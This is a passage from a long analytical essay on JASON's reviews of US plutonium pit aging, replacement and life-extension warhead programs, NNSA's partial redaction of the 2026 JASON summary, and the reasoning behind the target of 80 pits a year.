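Los Alamos was right about the science, because JASON defines a pit's lifetime by the margin of a particular weapon, and a test of a sample a few centimeters long cannot measure that margin. Spaulding (2025) explains in *Plutonium Pit Production*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that a pit also contains other materials that may age sooner than the plutonium. But Livermore, like the outsiders, went too far. A caption in its own article said the results had increased confidence that pits would work as designed for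 up to 150 years.

The Study Group denied that it had extrapolated from plutonium to pits. It replied that greater confidence about the main aging effects meant greater confidence overall, even if the experiments did not cover everything. This is reasonable, since swelling had been one of the most serious worries, but it does not justify saying that a pit will last 150 years.

The two sides were closer than they sounded on the practical question of whether to replace aging pits. Los Alamos agreed that aging did not require the country to make new pits to replace deployed ones, and it had no plans to do so. It wanted a limited manufacturing capability for other reasons, such as meeting stricter safety standards. The Study Group called this "a new and useful admission."

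### The 2019 letter

By 2018, JASON's lifetime estimates were more than a decade old. Senate appropriators asked for a new "estimate of minimum and likely" lifetimes for the pits in current warheads, and for an opinion on whether modified weapons could reuse old pits, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022).

JASON did not produce those estimates. NNSA (2020) told the Senate that the request was too broad for a single summer. NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed to split the work into two phases. In the first, JASON would write a short letter about developments since 2006. The second would begin with an assessment of whether a full study was necessary.

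The narrower charge contained two questions: whether past and planned research could provide a sound basis for estimating lifetimes, and what could be done to increase margins "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability." The second question presupposed that the country would make pits again, so nobody had asked JASON whether that was necessary.

In its letter of November 23, 2019, JASON wrote that current assessments did not "indicate any impending issues for the stockpile." It credited the laboratories with important progress, especially on artificially aged samples, but concluded that over the previous decade they had not given enough priority to studying aging and its effect on primaries. NNSA's own advisory committee had reached the same conclusion in 2018, according to GAO.

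JASON also questioned the simulation codes, which the laboratories had checked against nuclear tests of younger pits. It thought the codes might be "out of their domain of validity" when applied to old pits. A code used outside its domain can produce a precise, plausible answer that is wrong. The same doubt applies to the 2006 estimates, which also relied on simulations, although JASON did not withdraw them.

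In the letter, JASON asked for a focused program to determine how long aging would take to become unacceptable. It wanted experiments that would give clear results and minimize both false alarms, which could lead the government to replace sound pits, and missed problems, which could leave it relying on bad ones. JASON was also cautious about adding margin, because some changes could take a warhead further from the designs the United States had tested.

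JASON then urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible," in parallel with the research. It argued that rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that the stockpile would include some 80-year-old pits even in the best case. That delay is a reason to rebuild as a precaution, since nobody could say when aging would become a problem, but it does not show that 80-year-old pits would be bad. Eighty years is less than either of the minimums from 2006, and the public letter gives no evidence that those minimums were too high.

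The letter frustrated outside experts. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Federation of American Scientists that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support quick production. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland pointed to the letter's call for a program to determine the timescales of aging, which he took to mean that existing research had not established them.

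An NNSA official told Scientific American that a lack of data, not a failure by JASON, had prevented a new estimate. The article suggested that NNSA may have neglected the research because it did not want to know the answer, since very long lifetimes would weaken the case for a factory. It gave no direct evidence, and simple neglect after a reassuring review would explain the lack of data equally well.

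JASON depended on NNSA's stopgap contract when it wrote the letter, and the letter's recommendation on manufacturing suited NNSA. These facts could also raise suspicion of JASON, but the letter criticized NNSA's research program, and NNSA's plan to make at least 80 pits a year predated the letter. Spaulding traces that plan to 2009 and 2010.

### The ten-year research plan

NNSA accepted the findings and promised to give aging research a higher priority. Congress then directed it to write a ten-year research plan, which NNSA submitted in September 2021. NNSA's *Research Program Plan for Plutonium and Pit Aging* (2021) traces the effort to a national strategy that the agency set up in 2017, before either of the critical reviews.

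The plan is meant to help Los Alamos and Livermore estimate pit lifetimes with more confidence for every type of weapon in the stockpile. The laboratories need a separate estimate for each type because weapons differ in their military requirements and in the conditions they experience, and those conditions can affect how the plutonium ages. According to GAO, NNSA estimated in the plan that the experiments, modeling and simulation would cost about $1 billion for fiscal years 2021 to 2030. That estimate excludes the cost of new facilities, most importantly a set of instruments in Nevada for experiments in which plutonium does not reach criticality. The laboratories also need more artificially aged samples.

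Congress has made the plan's milestones a legal obligation. The U.S. Code's *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging* requires NNSA's advisory committee to review progress every two years and NNSA to try to arrange a JASON assessment by 2030. By October 1, 2031, the head of NNSA must tell Congress whether the agency has met the milestones. If it has not, the only stated consequence is that NNSA must explain why and set new dates. Still, a legal deadline makes it harder to quietly neglect the research, as happened after 2006.

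### The 2026 study

JASON reviewed the plan's first five years in the study it finished in March 2026. In the public summary, which NNSA at first withheld, JASON reported that tests before 2010 had found no loss of any property that mattered to a weapon in plutonium as old as the stockpile's, partly because of self-repair. After 2010 the laboratories began to see some effects of aging in plutonium of that age and in artificially aged samples.

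The summary does not identify the effects or give their size. JASON described them as gradual and found that they "do not call into question present weapons performance." It wrote that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly."

This does not necessarily contradict Livermore's optimistic 2012 article, which reported on slow tests of small samples. JASON had already warned in 2006 that such tests might reveal little about an implosion, and in 2026 it recommended measuring the properties of plutonium "under weapons-relevant conditions." The newer effects may have appeared in experiments closer to those conditions, though the public summary does not confirm this.

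JASON thought the laboratories were on track to deliver updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon, as a function of pit age, by fiscal year 2030, subject to several conditions that included proper funding and clear priorities. The Nevada instruments are late, and JASON wanted the laboratories to start experiments with them before 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. The 2030 assessments may therefore lack some of the most useful evidence.

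JASON demanded outside review of statistical work and was especially worried about analyses of historical data collected for other purposes. It did not name the data, but the description fits the records of nuclear tests, which designers mostly conducted for reasons other than studying aging. Someone who uses old repair bills to find out how age affects cars has a similar problem. The older cars are also different models with different owners, and a clever analysis can easily mistake one of these differences for an effect of age. In a small data set, the result may also depend on choices that only the analyst knows about.

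In JASON's opinion, the laboratories had already searched the test records thoroughly by 2006. If someone now reports a strong new signal from the same records, officials have good reason to ask other statisticians to check it before changing a weapon's lifetime. JASON did not say whether it was reacting to an actual result, or whether such a result made aging look worse or better, but the warning applies in either case.

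### Whether the three verdicts conflict

The three reviews are easier to compare once their questions are side by side.

| Year | What JASON examined | Present condition | Future condition | Making new pits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The laboratories' lifetime estimates | No near-term concern | More than 100 years for most types | No recommendation in the public summary |
| 2019 | Research since 2006 | No impending issues | Timescale still to be determined | As quickly as possible |
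| 2026 | The research plan and its likely results | Performance not in question | New assessments due by 2030 | Capability that "may be needed" |

The studies agree about the present condition of the pits. In *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) rightly consider the latest study notable mainly for its consistency with the earlier ones.

The reviews are harder to reconcile about the future. In 2006 JASON gave a minimum lifetime, but in 2019 it wrote that more research was needed to determine when aging would become unacceptable. Both statements can be true, because a minimum lifetime is not a prediction of when a pit will fail. But if the codes might be invalid for old pits, the minimum is less certain than it seemed in 2006. JASON has not publicly reaffirmed or replaced the 100-year figure. The figure is still useful evidence that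 most pits should last decades more, but it is a poor basis for deciding exactly when to replace them.

In 2006, JASON expected that much less research effort would be enough, but in 2019 it complained that the laboratories had done too little. It had also recommended further experiments in 2006, so the complaint was fair, though its earlier reassurance may have contributed to the neglect.

Between 2019 and 2026, JASON went from treating pit manufacturing as urgent to treating it as an option the government should have available. The newer wording fits the published evidence better, though JASON still wanted NNSA to establish the capability. The policy argument over how many pits to make, and when, also depends on factors other than aging.

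JASON's 2026 finding was about present performance, but campaigners have sometimes read it too broadly. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding said JASON had found that aging did not threaten the "integrity" of the current stockpile. The youngest Rocky Flats pits will be 41 in 2030, and many may have to serve for decades after that. The new assessments are supposed to cover those later decades.

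## Reviews of rebuilt and replacement warheads

Even if a warhead's plutonium stays sound for a century, technicians replace other parts as they wear out, factories adopt new methods, and the military may want features that the original lacked. The old nuclear tests are evidence about the devices tested, so the more a warhead differs from those devices, the more its certification rests on calculation and judgment. JASON has applied this principle to everything from copies of old parts to an entirely new warhead.

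### Copying old parts

*Remanufacture* (Drell, Jeanloz et al., 1999) reviewed the Energy Department's effort to resume making warhead parts after it had closed several factories. Six of the fourteen authors had served on the 1995 panel. The whole study is public.

Planners at the time often scheduled replacements for the end of a "design life" of 20 or 25 years. The reviewers wrote that no such design life existed, because nobody had asked the designers for a weapon that would go bad after 20 years. They wanted replacements to be scheduled based on inspections, with about ten years' warning before a part became unacceptable.

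Sandia gave the reviewers a count of faults serious enough to require official action, sorted by weapon age, but inspectors had seen few old weapons. An earlier analysis of such faults had produced a worst-case estimate that rose sharply after about 25 years, even though the oldest weapons had shown virtually no faults. Small samples have this effect because a few successes cannot rule out a high fault rate.

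Drell and colleagues instead assumed that the fault rate changes smoothly with age, which let them use the data from weapons of different ages together. Their best fit was a straight line,

*p* = 0.0026 + 0.00036*y*

where *p* is the chance that an inspection finds a fault and *y* is the weapon's age in years. The rate is about 0.6 percent at 10 years and 1.3 percent at 30.

The assumption is reasonable, but it largely excludes the sudden deterioration that people feared, and the reviewers admitted that the data could not rule out such deterioration. Inspectors had examined only 59 weapons older than 27 years. They found no faults, but the formula predicts fewer than one in a sample of that size. To detect an extra 1 percent of faults at age 30, they would have to inspect at least 800 weapons of about that age, which the reviewers called impractical. The reviewers advised the department to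 inspect more of the oldest weapons instead of choosing at random.

The study also estimated how many weapons the factories would have to replace. Suppose each weapon has a small chance *λ* of going bad in any year, and the factories always replace the oldest. If they replace *r* weapons a year in a stockpile of *N*, the average age settles at *N*/2*r*, and the share of bad weapons at roughly

*λN* / 2*r*

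In an illustrative stockpile of 10,000 weapons with a *λ* of 0.001, replacing 100 weapons a year leaves about 5 percent of the stockpile bad, and replacing 400 leaves a little over 1 percent.

This calculation treats a new weapon as equal to the one it replaces. That was doubtful for pits, because Los Alamos planned to make them by a different process. The reviewers asked whether a new pit had to match the tested ones as closely as possible, and they saw two alternatives. The laboratories could use experiments and simulations to show that the differences were harmless, or they could increase the warhead's margin until small differences didn't matter. The reviewers gave no figures of their own, but they recommended calculating how much margin the laboratories could add and setting a prudent limit on how much the new process might remove.

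The reviewers were also worried about staffing. Every laboratory and factory they dealt with expressed grave concern about the age of its workforce, because experienced staff had been lost to budget cuts and not replaced. One suggestion was to have recent graduates rebuild a device using only the written records, to find out what the records left out.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Congress first funded the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) program in the fiscal year 2005 budget. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), lawmakers described it only as a program to improve "existing weapons and their components." By March 2007 it had become a program to develop a new warhead. NNSA chose a design from Livermore over one from Los Alamos, and Congress and the administration agreed that the warhead would enter the stockpile without a nuclear test.

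In *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, the physicist Hafemeister called Livermore's design the more cautious of the two and wrote that the government had tested it before. It is very unlikely that the tests covered the exact warhead, because there would then have been much less to dispute.

NNSA made its case for the RRW in *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). It argued that each replaced part moved an old warhead further from the design that nuclear tests had certified, making the warhead harder to vouch for. A new warhead could have better security features and be easier to make. It could also be heavier, which gave designers more freedom to make it reliable.

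Opponents could use the same principle against the RRW, because a new design may depart from the tested ones all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) records that some people drew a third conclusion, that the link to the tested designs was becoming so weak that only nuclear tests could maintain confidence.

QMU helps compare old and new warheads by the ratio of margin to uncertainty. For example, an old warhead with a margin of 20 units and an uncertainty of 10 has a ratio of 2. A new design might double the margin to 40, but if its uncertainty is 25, the ratio drops to 1.6. The uncertainty could well be larger because the designers would have less test data on a new warhead.

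A National Academies panel had considered this problem in 2002. According to Hafemeister, its members thought stewardship could maintain the existing warheads. They did not believe it would allow the laboratories to certify new nuclear designs without tests, unless officials accepted substantially less confidence or returned to much simpler weapons. They also thought that people who expected aging to cause problems the science couldn't handle were underestimating the science.

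Hafemeister added evidence from NNSA's records of faults. Six faults in the nuclear stages of current warhead types had required a retrofit or a major redesign. All six were design flaws, found on average 1.8 years after production began. Six cases are not many, but they suggest that old designs have already been through their most dangerous period, while a new one would have to go through it without nuclear tests.

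### What the 2007 review found missing

Lawmakers requested a JASON review of the RRW in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association. NNSA asked the group to concentrate on the Livermore design. In its September 2007 public summary, the group wrote, "Certification is not yet assured," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*.

JASON found that NNSA's plan for certifying the new warhead needed further development. *JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis 2007), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, reproduces the main recommendations. JASON wanted more work on quantitative measures of how closely the warhead was connected to the old nuclear tests. It also wanted more nonnuclear experiments, so that simulations could predict when a device would fail and the laboratories would know the limits of the simulations' validity. The laboratories also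 had to learn how the warhead's materials would age together over several decades. Other gaps concerned manufacturing and a technology meant to make a stolen weapon useless.

The request for quantitative measures is the most revealing because both sides were arguing about which warhead was closer to the tested designs, and the experts did not yet have a satisfactory way to measure how close a warhead was to them.

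NNSA presented the review as good news, saying JASON had concluded that the current approach, with technical, experimental and peer review "enhancements," could determine that the RRW was certifiable without a nuclear test. That reading is defensible, but the same work could also have shown that the RRW was not certifiable without one. Lewis mocked the reference to enhancements. His first impression was that NNSA's plan might have produced a warhead that nobody could certify without a test.

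NNSA was franker in its letter to Congress. An excerpt published by Arms Control Wonk (2007) lists failure modes, manufacturing and the security technologies as needing more study, and mentions JASON's call for "rigorous and in-depth peer review." The blog also pointed out that NNSA could have advertised JASON's endorsement of QMU but didn't.

### What Congress did with the review

The Bush administration asked for $89 million for the RRW in fiscal year 2008. Congress gave NNSA none of it, and the Obama administration later abandoned the program.

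JASON's review was only partly responsible for the program's failure. The House had voted against funding it in July 2007, before the review was finished, and many members wanted a new nuclear strategy before they paid for a new warhead. JASON's earlier finding that most pits would last more than a century had also weakened the case for replacing them. The review probably made the program harder to save, because supporters could no longer describe certification as a formality.

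JASON's influence on what Congress funded instead of the RRW is much clearer. Congress still wanted to know how a warhead like the RRW could be certified, so it created a program called Advanced Certification, citing JASON's findings. The National Academies list the program's five parts: stronger independent peer review and better computational tools, the physics of safety and security mechanisms, failure modes, manufacturing processes, and system-level requirements. JASON had identified most of these as gaps.

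### The 2009 study of life extension

Without the RRW, NNSA continued to extend the lives of old warheads by replacing their parts. Collina reports in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* that the House subcommittee on strategic forces asked for a JASON study comparing this approach with new designs. The subcommittee released the study's public summary on November 19, 2009.

NNSA asked JASON to examine how changes accumulate over a warhead's life, how to measure the resulting risk, and how the difficulty of certification varies between repair strategies. It also asked for advice on organizing science and production to reduce future risk. The charge repeated four concerns from an earlier JASON study: the link to nuclear test data, unavoidable manufacturing differences, added safety and security features, and thresholds of failure.

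NNSA also supplied the definitions of the three strategies, which appear in JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009).

| Strategy | What it changes | What JASON found |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbishment | Parts give way to new ones of nearly identical design or equivalent function | Similar methods could extend warhead lifetimes for decades |
| Reuse | The warhead gets surplus pits or secondaries from other types | Some options require a better understanding of boosting |
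| Replacement | Some or all parts give way to modern designs | Some options require a better understanding of boosting |

NNSA's definitions were not quite neutral. It defined refurbishment by what technicians do, but its definition of replacement included larger margins, easier manufacturing, better safety and even a smaller stockpile. Part of JASON's job was to judge whether replacement would deliver larger margins that people could trust.

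The members found "no evidence" that changes from aging and life extension had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. They expected that methods similar to those in use could keep the warheads in service for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence."

That record came from fairly modest changes. According to Collina, life extension had mostly replaced nonnuclear parts and in some cases the secondary, but had never changed a primary. The finding supports more work of the same kind but is weak evidence about more ambitious changes.

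A finding of "no evidence" also depends on how hard people have looked. In the same summary, JASON warned that surveillance of the stockpile was "becoming inadequate." Congressional staff told Collina that NNSA was concerned about problems that better surveillance might uncover.

Officials had also modified the military requirements for some warheads so that the warheads could remain certified. JASON attributed the changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had originally performed, rather than to aging. If so, some warheads had probably never fully met their requirements, and it took years of research to find this out. JASON thought that life extension could restore all but one of the major original requirements.

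Congress wanted a comparison of the strategies, but the members declined to rank them. They found that the difficulty of certifying a change depends on the design details and the resulting margins and uncertainties, "not simply" on which strategy it belongs to. This is a more useful version of the argument about distance, because a small change near a threshold of failure may matter more than a large one elsewhere. Counting new parts is therefore a poor way to measure how far a warhead has departed from its tested design.

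Refurbishment had one clear limitation. It could not add the safety and security features then proposed for the nuclear explosive package in missile warheads, which would require reuse or replacement. JASON took no position on whether the country needed these features.

Some readers saw a more decisive verdict in the study. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, wrote, "Warhead replacement is dead. Or it should be." Kristensen and Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists said the study unambiguously rejected claims that reliability required new warheads. Kristensen and Oelrich's reading is closer to the text than Lewis's, because JASON had removed the main reliability argument for replacement but also recommended studying the benefits and difficulties of reuse and replacement in case the requirements changed.

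JASON ended its findings with a warning about the expertise that every strategy depends on and that exists only in the weapons program. It thought this expertise was under threat from an unstable program, a sense that the work no longer mattered, and worsening working conditions. Lewis took this as a polite complaint that the campaign for new warheads had politicized a technical question and hurt morale. JASON didn't blame anyone in the summary, and supporters of new warheads could equally have blamed the cancellation of the RRW.

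### The laboratory directors' objections

In December 2009 Representative Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories for their views on the study. They replied in January, and Turner released the letters in March 2010. Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* quotes Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos and George Miller of Livermore. In his letter, Sandia's director, Hunter (2010), responds to JASON's findings one by one.

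| JASON's public summary | The director's objection |
|---|---|
| Warheads could last for decades with no anticipated loss in confidence | Miller: without the classified discussion, this understates the challenges and risks |
| Greater scientific understanding improves predictions and estimates of margin and uncertainty | Anastasio: greater understanding will not necessarily increase confidence |
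| There is no evidence that accumulated changes have increased the risk to certification | Hunter: this does not apply to nonnuclear parts or to the whole warhead |
| Officials modified some military requirements to maintain certification | Hunter: relaxing requirements to fit performance is not sustainable or optimal |

Hunter's objection about nonnuclear parts is a good one and the easiest to check. In a footnote, JASON defined "warhead" as the nuclear explosive package and its nonnuclear components, so the main finding covered both, but Hunter wrote that the study had focused on the package. Sandia's nonnuclear parts age and become obsolete, and he did not believe that the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements. Replacing these parts is compatible with keeping the tested nuclear design, since the new ones do not need nuclear tests.

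Hunter also complained that people were confusing assessment with certification. A warhead can be in the condition experts expect and still fall short of the military's original requirements. JASON had disclosed the modified requirements, but few of the people who celebrated the main finding mentioned them.

Anastasio was right that research can bring bad news. For example, the requirements were modified after better science showed that some weapons performed less well than people had believed. JASON had expected better estimates of margins and uncertainties, but it had not promised that they would be reassuring.

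Miller's objection is the hardest to assess because it rests on classified material. NNSA had made a similar comment when the summary came out, saying that certain findings gave a different impression without the full report. According to the blog LANL: The Back Story (2010), Anastasio's letter included a short passage from the classified report that seemed to favor replacement, but without enough context to show what the reviewers had meant. Miller gave a more concrete example. The factories had struggled to remake a material needed for one refurbished warhead, so even a faithful copy could be difficult to produce. Yet Miller also thought that life extension had succeeded so far and would probably continue to succeed.

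The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* observed that none of the directors said the stockpile needed new warhead designs or nuclear tests. The association suspected that the directors wanted more money and flexibility for their laboratories. Mello went further in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), accusing Anastasio and Miller of lobbying. He pointed out that their letters began with the features they thought warheads should have, which is a policy question.

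The directors had an institutional interest, but they would also have to certify the warheads. Their public position soon softened. In April they endorsed the Obama administration's new nuclear policy, which ruled out nuclear tests and allowed all three strategies, with any replacement parts based on previously tested designs. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reports that in July they told the Senate they were comfortable with the policy, although ten of their predecessors had voiced concerns. By then the administration had requested about 10 percent more for NNSA's weapons work.

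### The 2015 study of shared designs

The government's next plan, known as "3+2," would have reduced the stockpile to three nuclear explosive packages for missiles and two types of air-carried warhead. Each missile package would have to work on both Air Force and Navy missiles. Congress ordered a review, which JASON completed in January 2015.

A mistake in a design does more harm when more warheads share it. JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015) distinguishes failures that engineers understand from those they do not. One good design with careful production and inspection is the best protection against a well-understood failure, and a second design adds little except work. A second type can help against unknown flaws, even if experts consider it less reliable.

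Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a hidden flaw disables every type A warhead, and a 10 percent chance that one disables every type B warhead. A force made up entirely of type A has a 5 percent chance of failing completely. If half the force is type B and the flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.5 percent, while the expected share of working warheads drops only from 95 to 92.5 percent. But if both types contain the same part, with a 2 percent chance of a disabling flaw, the chance of complete failure is at least 2 percent.

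JASON was "not aware of a compelling analysis" of whether sharing packages between missiles would reduce cost, delay or risk overall. A package designed for two missiles might have a smaller margin than one designed for only one. The plan would also save less testing than its name suggested, because three packages in two kinds of reentry vehicle make six assemblies that would each need their own tests. NNSA replied that every weapon would still have to meet its requirements, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

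The plan also raised the old question of how far a warhead could depart from tested designs. One option was to pair existing pits with a less sensitive explosive than the one they were designed for. Each element was familiar, but far fewer nuclear tests were relevant to the combination, and JASON warned that its performance might be more uncertain than that of current primaries. JASON found the laboratories' early work encouraging but thought it was too soon to say whether the combination could be certified. It supported further study because the safety benefits could be considerable.

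JASON repeated its 2009 warning about expertise in stronger terms. The members thought NNSA's plans for using its people and facilities looked "erratic", and officials had just postponed design work on the first shared warhead by about five years. Skills decline or disappear without regular use, so JASON wanted a steady schedule of work even when no new warhead was due.

A 2016 JASON letter again found adequate margins in every weapon in the stockpile. But the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the laboratories lacked some of the equipment they needed for plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These experiments are one of the few ways to reduce uncertainty about a changed primary without a nuclear test.

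## What Congress and the public are shown

Most people who argue about JASON's conclusions have read only a few pages of its reviews. NNSA decides how much of a review of its own program to release, and has released anything from nearly a whole report to two blacked-out pages. Both NNSA and its critics cite these documents in the dispute over whether to spend tens of billions of dollars on new pits.

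### What an outsider can check

The full report on a warhead question is usually classified, so most people have to rely on others' descriptions of it. In 2009, for example, NNSA said the classified study of life extension "validates our basic scientific approach," according to Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades*. Outsiders could not tell whether that description was fair.

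Other reports contain few or no secrets but still have a restricted readership. The sponsor can limit who receives a document even if it is unclassified. An outsider can request such a report under the Freedom of Information Act, and NNSA may withhold only what the law's exemptions cover. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the 2005 QMU report this way. It later used the Act to get a redacted 2011 study of weapons physics, as it describes in *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons*.

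JASON also writes short unclassified versions of its secret studies. They vary a great deal in how much they tell a reader.

| Document | How outsiders got it | What they can check | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 QMU report | Records request | Definitions, arithmetic and reasoning | Weapons data behind the ratios |
| 2007 summary on pit lifetimes | Public summary | The authors, the questions, the definition of lifetime and the kinds of evidence | The lifetime of each weapon's pit |
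| 2019 letter on pit aging | Public letter | The questions and the general advice | The formal findings, which are in a secret appendix |
| 2026 summary on plutonium aging | Records request, after a blacked-out copy | Whether other people quote it accurately | The authors, the measurements and any lifetime figure |

A reader of the QMU report could redo its calculations and notice that its 2 percent rate of expert error came from informal conversations. The 2007 summary can't be checked that way, but it shows how JASON got from the evidence to its verdict. The 2019 letter contains much less detail. In it, JASON urged the government to resume making pits quickly, but put its findings in an appendix marked Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons information. Without the appendix, a reader can't tell whether the findings justify resuming production quickly.

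Congress can get more than the public does. NNSA sent the 2019 letter to a Senate subcommittee more than four months after JASON wrote it, along with responses from Los Alamos and Livermore and a report by NNSA's own advisory committee (NNSA 2020). GAO has also briefed lawmakers in secret on the aging research, and it published an unclassified summary in 2024. But most members are not specialists, and they have to use the public versions when they argue in public.

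### The blacked-out summary of 2026

JASON had not yet finished its latest pit study when members of Congress wrote to the Energy Secretary in December 2025 that it "may call into question the wisdom of the current pit production program," in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025).

The unclassified summary is dated March 25, 2026. Its title includes the word "Unclassified," but JASON's cover page limits distribution to NNSA and its contractors, citing "Critical Technology." The cover page refers other requests to NNSA's Defense Programs office, which runs the weapons work.

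NNSA was meanwhile asking for public comments on its pit factories' draft environmental impact statement, a legally required study of a project's effects and alternatives. On July 6, lawyers for several groups suing over the project demanded that NNSA release three documents, including the JASON study, before comments closed on July 16, according to *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period* (Coghlan, 2026). Coghlan directs Nuclear Watch New Mexico, one of the groups that had requested the summary.

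On July 15, the day before the deadline, NNSA sent the summary to Nuclear Watch and the Union of Concerned Scientists with all the text on both pages blacked out. Each page of JASON's text is marked "(b) (5)," the exemption for internal government documents that an agency would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. Agencies mostly use it to protect advice given before a decision, so that advisers can be candid. Classified information has its own exemption, which NNSA did not claim.

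The exemption could plausibly cover JASON's recommendations. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the finding that plutonium "appears to be aging slowly," because it generally does not protect facts that an agency can separate from the advice. "Critical Technology" is also an unconvincing reason, since the text describes the research only in general terms.

The Union of Concerned Scientists objected the same day in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). Spaulding pointed out that both earlier pit studies had public summaries and asked whether NNSA was suppressing "scientific analyses that run counter to their program." The question was reasonable, though the word "Unclassified" on the cover did not by itself entitle the public to the text.

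NNSA released a readable copy on August 7, more than four months after the date on the summary and 22 days after comments closed. It blacked out only a contact's name. It is unclear why NNSA changed its mind. Clements (2026), in *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report Showing Plutonium Pit Aging*, credits the records requests and a threatened lawsuit. In the earlier blacked-out copy, NNSA gave no reason for the redactions beyond the exemption.

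Deliberate suppression is possible but not obvious from the readable text. The finding about slow aging was awkward for NNSA, but the same two pages contained JASON's recommendation that NNSA establish pit production, which the agency could have quoted. An overcautious records office might have withheld both.

In the draft statement, NNSA told the public that many aging pits "will have to be replaced with new ones in the coming years." Whatever the motive for the delay, it meant that people who wanted to dispute this before the deadline could not use the newest independent evidence. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in its *Supplemental Comment on Draft Plutonium Pit PEIS (DOE/EIS-0573)* (2026), asked NNSA to accept late comments and to consider the study in the final version. Clements, who directs Savannah River Site Watch, a South Carolina watchdog group, made a similar request on August 13 and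 again asked for the full report. In September the Arms Control Association reported that NNSA was still withholding it.

### Where the figure of 80 pits a year comes from

NNSA's current plan, from 2018, calls for Los Alamos to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to make 50. In 2019, Congress required by law the capacity to make 80 a year, according to the Arms Control Association. NNSA is also studying higher rates. On posters for public hearings in May 2026, NNSA (2026) gave maximums of 80 at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, or 205 together. These figures are for an environmental study and are not a production target.

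None of JASON's public documents on pits recommends an annual production rate. In a 2018 interview with Physics Today, Donald Cook, a former head of NNSA's defense programs, explained how someone might arrive at one. The stockpile then had 3,882 warheads. If every pit lasts 100 years, replacing them all takes about 40 a year. But the newest pits were already about 30 years old, so production would have to catch up, and Cook put the rate at 65 to 70. He raised it to about 80 to keep the average age of the pits from rising over the next 30 years.

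A rough formula shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose that NNSA replaces every pit in a stockpile of 3,882, that the newest dates from 1989, and that the factories work at a steady rate from year *S* until the last old pit reaches the end of its life, *L* years after it was made. The number of pits they must make each year is

3,882 / (1989 + *L* − *S*)

| How long pits last | Pits per year if production starts in 2030 | Pits per year if production starts in 2050 |
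|---|---|---|
| 85 years | 88 | 162 |
| 100 years | 66 | 100 |
| 150 years | 36 | 44 |

Waiting until 2050 nearly doubles the size of the factory the country needs if pits last 85 years, and makes little difference if they last 150. JASON's reviews can therefore help a great deal in choosing a date and a production rate. But the formula also assumes that the stockpile stays the same size and that no warhead reuses an old pit, and neither assumption is about plutonium.

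Mello preferred to wait until 2050. He told Physics Today that NNSA could start then and still replace the whole stockpile in 25 years, because two shifts of workers could make 160 pits a year. Cook replied that a second shift would not double output, because some heat treatments take up to 72 hours and occupy the sealed workspaces the whole time. Doubling production could take twice the staff and equipment. If so, Mello's plan would save less money, because it would eventually need a factory twice as large.

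Outsiders can do only part of this calculation. An NNSA official told Physics Today that the agency had also used factors other than aging to set the figure of 80, and that these were classified.

### New pits as insurance

NNSA and Los Alamos argue that the country should not wait for proof of a problem. In 2021, Los Alamos director Thom Mason said of the existing pits that "we can't prove that they will fail," but that nobody could prove they would work until a given date either. Mason proposed removing the doubt by making new pits immediately, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026).

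JASON supports part of this argument, since it recommended restoring pit production in both 2019 and 2026. But insurance can be too expensive, and how much to buy depends on the size of the risk. Mason's standard doesn't help determine that amount, because no experiment could prove that a pit will work decades from now. The standard also applies to new pits, which would be made by a different process and without nuclear testing.

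NNSA has sometimes made JASON's support look broader than it was. It told the Senate in 2020 that it agreed with JASON's recommendations, and wrote in the next paragraph that it was on a path to at least 80 pits a year. A reader could easily conclude that JASON had endorsed that number. Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* went further, reporting that the scientists had backed a plan to start building at once. In the public letter, JASON urged a quick return to manufacturing but didn't say how many pits to make or where, and didn't mention NNSA's plan.

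Some weapons scientists went beyond the insurance argument and disputed JASON's 2006 verdict. Terry Wallace, who directed Los Alamos in 2018, told Physics Today, "We disagree significantly." He noted that aging also affects how plutonium interacts with the other parts of a weapon, and worried that an enemy could flood an incoming warhead with neutrons, which might destroy an old pit but leave a new one undamaged.

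Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert and former director of Los Alamos, said that scientists at the two laboratories had been under pressure to agree on an answer JASON could review, and that they had left important questions unresolved. If so, JASON may not have seen the full extent of their disagreement. Hecker added that Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted results from underground experiments, and that the new interpretation suggested the lifetime estimates needed revision.

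JASON's 2026 warning about statistical analyses of historical data might refer to this work, but outsiders can't tell whether JASON examined Hecker's evidence and found it weak, or never saw it.

### New pits for new warheads

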